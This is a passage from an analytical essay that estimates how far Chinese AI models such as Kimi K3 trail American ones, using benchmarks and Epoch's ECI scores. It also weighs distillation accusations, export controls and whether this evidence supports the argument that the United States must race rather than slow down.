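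V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model close enough in price and ability for CAISI to compare.

### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, was the first model since R1 to make many people think that China had caught up. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

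scaling01 put K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index at only 1.2 to 1.6 months, because K3 scored above Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and below Fable 5, which was 37 days older. But agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of that index, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. Moonshot's own selection of 35 tests was also lopsided, with 24 on vision or agent tasks and none on cybersecurity.

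K3's abilities are very uneven. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it was the first Chinese model to top a ranking of website code based on human preference. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, K3 scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%.

Most people who weighed K3's strengths and weaknesses together estimated that it trailed American models by about five months. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, estimated three to five. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the lag was at least four months and most likely six, and suspected that K3 did better on benchmarks than in practice. He added that "the months are denser now", because models improve faster than they used to. The unofficial ECI score calculated by scaling01 implied a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

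Epoch AI has since published an official score of 157.3 for K3. That is between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the lag is again 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so the lag could be anywhere from about three to eight months, even if the American scores are treated as exact.

The table gives lags for earlier Chinese models, calculated the same way. Each model had the highest ECI score of any Chinese model when it came out, and its lag is measured from the release dates of the American record-holders that scored just below and just above it.

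| Chinese model | Release | ECI | American models just below and above | Lag at release, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1–4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (update) | May 2025 | 142.0 | o1-mini, o1 | 5.3–8.5 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 3.3–3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 6.7–7.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0–6.4 |
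| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |

The lag shrank between November 2025 and July 2026, but R1 had been closer to the American frontier than K3 was. Chinese models fell back after R1, so K3 alone is weak evidence that China will catch up. The lag grows every day until the next strong Chinese release. By 1 September, no Chinese model had passed K3 on ECI, and the lag had reached roughly six to seven months. Epoch's seven-month average includes these waiting periods, which is one reason it is longer than most of the figures in the table.

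*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 beat GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity but stayed well below the leading American models. In one test, the models had to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders. The results are preliminary, and the assessment does not give a lag in months.

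### The 3% and 6% gaps in the press

News reports often describe the American lead as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the lead at around 3%.

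These percentages are gaps in score, and a 3% gap could mean a few weeks or most of a year, depending on how hard the tests are. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind, but on tasks that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 could lead it by at most 5 points. The gap can also shrink simply because both countries' models approach the maximum score. Single releases move it a lot too. It fell from 9% to 6% in the month when GLM-5.2 reached the top of a ranking for agentic programming.

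### Unreleased models and the autumn of 2026

These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test, and Epoch AI warns that leading American companies do not always release their best ones. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before any outside organization. Scaling01 estimates the model's ECI at 161, well above what K3 reached almost five months later. Counting Mythos from February would lengthen K3's lag only slightly, because other American models passed K3's level in early March. It would add far more to the gap between China's best model and the best one in use inside an American company. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but no comparable estimate exists for them.

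There is also no published estimate of how far Chinese models trail the American models of autumn 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4). In late November, Ahmed (2026) gave a figure of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, but it was a forecast of the lag that chip controls and other pressures might cause.

If the American frontier kept to Epoch's trend line after June, it stood at roughly 169 on ECI in early December, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175. To be four months behind that, a Chinese model would have to score about 164, nearly 7 points more than Kimi K3.

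## Does the evidence support the race argument?

Both supporters and opponents of the race argument have cited DeepSeek as evidence. The argument needs four premises:

1. China is so close that a slowdown would cost the United States its lead.
2. Chinese labs would advance just as fast without new American work to follow.
3. Only American speed preserves the lead.
4. China is racing for the same prize.

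### What a slowdown would cost

On 13 March 2025, seven weeks after R1 came out, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing," it wrote. It asked the federal government to shield companies from state laws on frontier model safety, giving as an example California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. OpenAI argued that such laws burden American companies and are harder to enforce against Chinese ones. It stood to gain from the exemption. In the same letter, it rated R1's reasoning as at best equal to that of several American models.

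The Trump administration was already inclined toward this view. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. In July, the White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan*, which called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and proposed withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome rules.

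Whether a safety measure would end the lead depends on how long it takes. For example, the White House now runs a voluntary 30-day review of new models, which delays a release by a month at most, and the company can train its next model in the meantime. A year without training new models would reduce the lead far more.

Suppose that the United States leads by *L* months and American progress stops for *S* months. If a fraction *f* of Chinese progress depends on new American work, Chinese labs advance by only (1 − *f*)*S* months in that time. The remaining lead is

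$$L - (1 - f)S$$

The table uses two values for the lead, 7 months (the average up to the end of 2025) and 4 months (slightly less than Kimi K3's lag at release). A negative number means China is ahead.

| Lead at the start | Slowdown | Lead left if *f* = 0 | Lead left if *f* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1 month | 6 | 6.5 |
| 7 months | 6 months | 1 | 4 |
| 7 months | 12 months | −5 | 1 |
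| 4 months | 1 month | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 months | 6 months | −2 | 1 |
| 4 months | 12 months | −8 | −2 |

A one-month delay leaves the United States with most of its lead in every case. A six-month stop could leave it four months ahead or two months behind, depending on the starting lead and on *f*.

Nobody knows *f*, and it would probably change during the slowdown. At the start, *f* might be close to zero, because Chinese labs would still have several months of American work to learn from. It would rise as they caught up and ran out of things to copy. If so, a long pause could easily erase the American lead but would be less likely to put China far ahead.

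### How much Chinese labs depend on American work

Chinese labs depend on American work most directly when they train on the outputs of American models. OpenAI began raising this concern privately soon after R1's release. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs through distillation (Taipei Times, 2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of breaking the company's terms of service to train on Claude's answers. It counted 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic concluded that the labs' advances depended "in significant part" on American models.

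In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American AI models. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. They also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them.

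None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the charges as an attack on China's AI development. DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when it told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train V3 might contain some of their output. China's Ministry of Commerce called similar American accusations baseless and a double standard in its July 2026 statement *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, saying that many American companies distill Chinese models. At least one American lab, Thinking Machines, has done so, using Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's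 Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

Counts of exchanges show how much data the labs collected, but not how much their models improved from it. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who has built open models, considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Moonshot's and MiniMax's might come to 150 to 400 billion tokens, which is enough to improve the later stages of training, but he did not think distillation was crucial even for them. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace, and generating those attempts takes most of the computation.

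When K3 came out, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that distillation had contributed at most "to a relatively small degree". The release dates support him on Fable 5. Fable came out only 37 days before K3, and even the much smaller V3 took almost two months to pretrain, so Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs only late in K3's training, though it could have used older American models for longer. Mowshowitz thought distillation was clearly part of the explanation for K3 but nowhere near all of it.

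The claim that DeepSeek copied R1 from American models is even weaker. Mahmood (2026) told Congress in April that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack". But R1-Zero made its large gains in mathematics through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, using a method that DeepSeek published. Outputs from American models may have helped to train V3, but they can't easily explain those gains.

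Ending distillation would therefore probably slow Chinese labs only somewhat. Beren (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* adds that labs inside big technology companies would suffer least, because they can train on data from the rest of the business.

But Chinese labs also follow American ones by learning which ideas work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that labs with plenty of computing power developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, and that labs with less can then replicate them. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, but releasing the model showed that long reasoning was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Lambert thinks Chinese labs are so economical partly because catching up costs less than inventing the next approach. So *f*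 is probably well above zero over a long pause, even if distillation matters little.

The agencies' accusation, if true, weakens the race argument's claim that China would surge ahead if American labs stopped developing new models. If distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, Chinese labs would soon run short of new material to copy.

### Export controls as an alternative to speed

Many people took R1 as proof that export controls don't work, which would leave the United States with little besides speed to keep it ahead. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued on 29 January that the controls might even be accelerating Chinese progress, because engineers with few chips learn to use them more efficiently.

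In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written the same week, Amodei argued that R1 made the controls more important. He first argued that V3 was not unusually cheap. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, and V3 came roughly a year after the American models people compared it with. V3 was also worse than those models, by what he estimated was a factor of two in training cost. A model eight times cheaper would therefore have been normal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so V3 was on trend at best. Amodei described V3 as close in performance to American models 7 to 10 months older and a good deal cheaper to train.

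He then argued that companies spend such savings on better models, so efficiency makes each chip more valuable without reducing demand. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips, but hardly $100 billion. He concluded that export controls would determine whether China had such systems at the same time as the United States.

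Amodei runs an American competitor of DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's founder described the same bottleneck. Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

The record since then is mixed. Amodei predicted that many companies would be able to make good reasoning models only for a short time, because the cost of reinforcement learning would rise. The Chinese lag grew after R1, but K3 reduced it again even though American companies had far more computing power. Quartz reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. If he is right, K3 is evidence of poor enforcement but not much evidence of what China could do without the chips. Amodei also wrote about smuggling chips but not about renting them. Renting has since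 given Chinese companies access to far more computing power than he thought anyone could smuggle.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that the controls slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the longer term. Nvidia held 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese-made chips had nearly 41% in 2025.

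Even leaky controls can help the United States stay ahead without moving faster. Each month they add to *L* lets it slow down for at least another month and keep the same lead. But Amodei did not propose using the time to slow down. He thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help make better AI systems. If so, a month's lead will matter more as AI takes over more of the research, and a pause now would give up less than a pause later.

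### What China is racing for

OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", though the company's known funding came from Liang's hedge fund.

Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, disputes that Beijing is aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He says Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government, and to make the country self-sufficient in chips. Spending plans partly support his view. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

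Liang, however, has said in interviews that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and Chan grants that both DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it. Lambert has visited many Chinese labs and thinks most of them want to build the most intelligent model they can, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Chan describes the state and Lambert the companies, so both can be right. The companies are ambitious enough to continue through an American pause, but the state's aims affect how much money and computing power they would get. Chan attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital, so Beijing might well change them if either became plentiful, or if an American pause gave it a chance to lead.

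### From a thin lead to a policy

Even if all four premises are true, they count only against measures that use up a large part of the lead. Better security for model weights takes little time and protects the lead from theft, and testing a finished model takes weeks. The argument is much stronger against a long pause by the United States alone, but in 2025 OpenAI used it against state safety laws without showing that any of them would cause months of delay. The argument also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If it can't, the winner could just be the first to have an accident.

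The premises also allow for slowing down together with China, and a small lead makes that option more attractive. With a lead of four months, the United States can't slow down alone for long without losing it, but if both countries slow down equally, the lead stays the same. Lambert wrote that K3 had opened an era of more competition and "a much higher need for coordination". Chan asked Congress to consider common safety protocols and communication channels with China, for the different reason that criminals can combine American and Chinese models to get around each company's safeguards. China's Commerce Ministry called for more dialogue on AI while threatening, in the same statement, to retaliate against sanctions.

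An agreement to slow down would be hard to verify. Each government would have to know that the other side's companies had complied, and American agencies accuse Chinese companies of disguising even their use of chatbots. A country that believes it is about to catch up also has less reason to sign.

Mowshowitz argues that the alarm over R1 sped up the race. In his view, DeepSeek's popular free app pushed American companies to release models and features sooner, and claims that China had caught up have repeatedly influenced policy in Washington. He compares this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians demanded more missiles to match a Soviet lead that did not exist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, provided some direct evidence of the effect on companies when he wrote in the last week of January 2025 that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. The effect may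 have been small, since American labs were already competing hard with each other and OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 came out.

### The argument over Kimi K3

Much of this happened again when Moonshot released K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared the lead "gone", largely because of K3's rankings on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. It warned that tougher safety rules "could slow U.S. labs just as China accelerates". *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) explicitly compared K3 with R1, though Nvidia's shares fell only a little over 2%, compared with 17% in January 2025. Mowshowitz complained that people were again inferring from one impressive benchmark that America had lost its lead.

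This time, however, the White House criticized the Chinese developer. Within a week of the release, Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. He also defended legitimate distillation and open-weight models because many American businesses and researchers rely on them, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Chinese Commerce Ministry said nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models. President Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in a speech the week K3 was released.

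K3 also led to a new argument about speed. In 2025, people had said that Chinese models forced American labs to move faster. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, now argued that open-weight models slow AI development because cheap competition leaves the leading labs with less profit to invest in the next model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported his warning that a world dominated by such models could end in "full AI communism". Lambert agreed that open models slow the frontier, but welcomed the slowdown because it would give society more time to prepare.

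Moonshot did not submit K3 to the White House's voluntary review. American safety rules will always have this gap, because anyone can download an open-weight model, no matter where its developer is based. Lambert expects open models to reach every dangerous capability eventually, regardless of the law. He would therefore use the months before an open model matches a closed one to test the closed model and strengthen defenses. He considers even nine months a short time for that.
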